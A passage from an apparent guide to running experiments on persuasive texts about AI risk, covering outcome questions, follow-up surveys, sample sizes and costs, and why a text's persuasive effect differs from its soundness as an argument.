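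Before and after reading, everyone types a probability for the same outcome into an empty box. If the estimates of version B's readers go from 24 to 30, and those of the music readers go from 24 to 28, the text accounts for two points and not six. The other three outcomes need a question each:

- For policy, mention a price: "Should the law require outside tests of advanced AI, even if new products then arrive a year later?"
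- For action, offer a link to a petition and count the clicks.
- For understanding, ask readers of A and B: "Suppose everything in the text is true, but humans stay in control anyway. Which of these could explain it?" The options might be that the AI never acts against people's wishes, that people manage to shut it down, that it is better at maths than any person, and that companies spend more on advertising. Readers who tick only the first two have found premises that the text left out.

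Two or three weeks later, testers can ask the same people the same questions again, and ask what they remember of the argument. Some won't reply, so testers should compare the groups using only the people who do, and check that one group hasn't lost many more people than the others.

These tests usually have too few readers. *AI Beliefs and Policy Preferences*, the registered plan for a randomized survey, calls for 250 people in each main group. An experiment of that size will usually detect a difference between 50 and 63 percent but miss one between 50 and 55 percent. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 readers, and at that rate three groups of 250 would cost about $1,200, plus the follow-up. It also helps to write down beforehand which outcome matters most, because with two versions and four outcomes, something will probably look like a success by luck.

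### Persuasive texts and good arguments

An experiment like this shows how a text affects its readers, but not whether that effect is justified. One of Wilson's four texts said that language models have the goal of maximizing a formula, which it described as roughly "output the next word" that best balances grammar, accuracy and harmlessness. Developers don't write such a formula, yet 72 percent of that text's readers said they were more concerned. Similarly, version A of the running example could beat version B because of what the word "minds" leads readers to assume.

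A good argument can also score badly. Someone who guesses that the chance of catastrophe is 24 percent, then learns that the typical expert says 5 percent, can sensibly lower their estimate, but a campaigner who counts only increases would call the argument a failure. Some readers don't change their estimate because they already accept the conclusion. At Harvard, three-quarters of the people who knew a great deal about the subject gave the same answer before and after the event.

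Anyone who always keeps the version that raises belief most will soon delete the experts' actual figure and all the counterarguments, since AI Impacts found that both lowered people's estimates. The remaining text works on people who never hear a reply, but most readers will eventually hear one. Testers can easily check for this by showing half of each group the best objection after the text. If version A's effect disappears and version B's doesn't, B is the better text even if A was ahead at first.

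A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested answering each counterargument instead of leaving it out. Wilson's most successful text does something like this. Two characters argue about whether to release a powerful system, and when one says regulation would let other countries catch up, the other says it would buy time. The text's lead over the others could be chance, but its readers had at least read an objection before they gave their answers.
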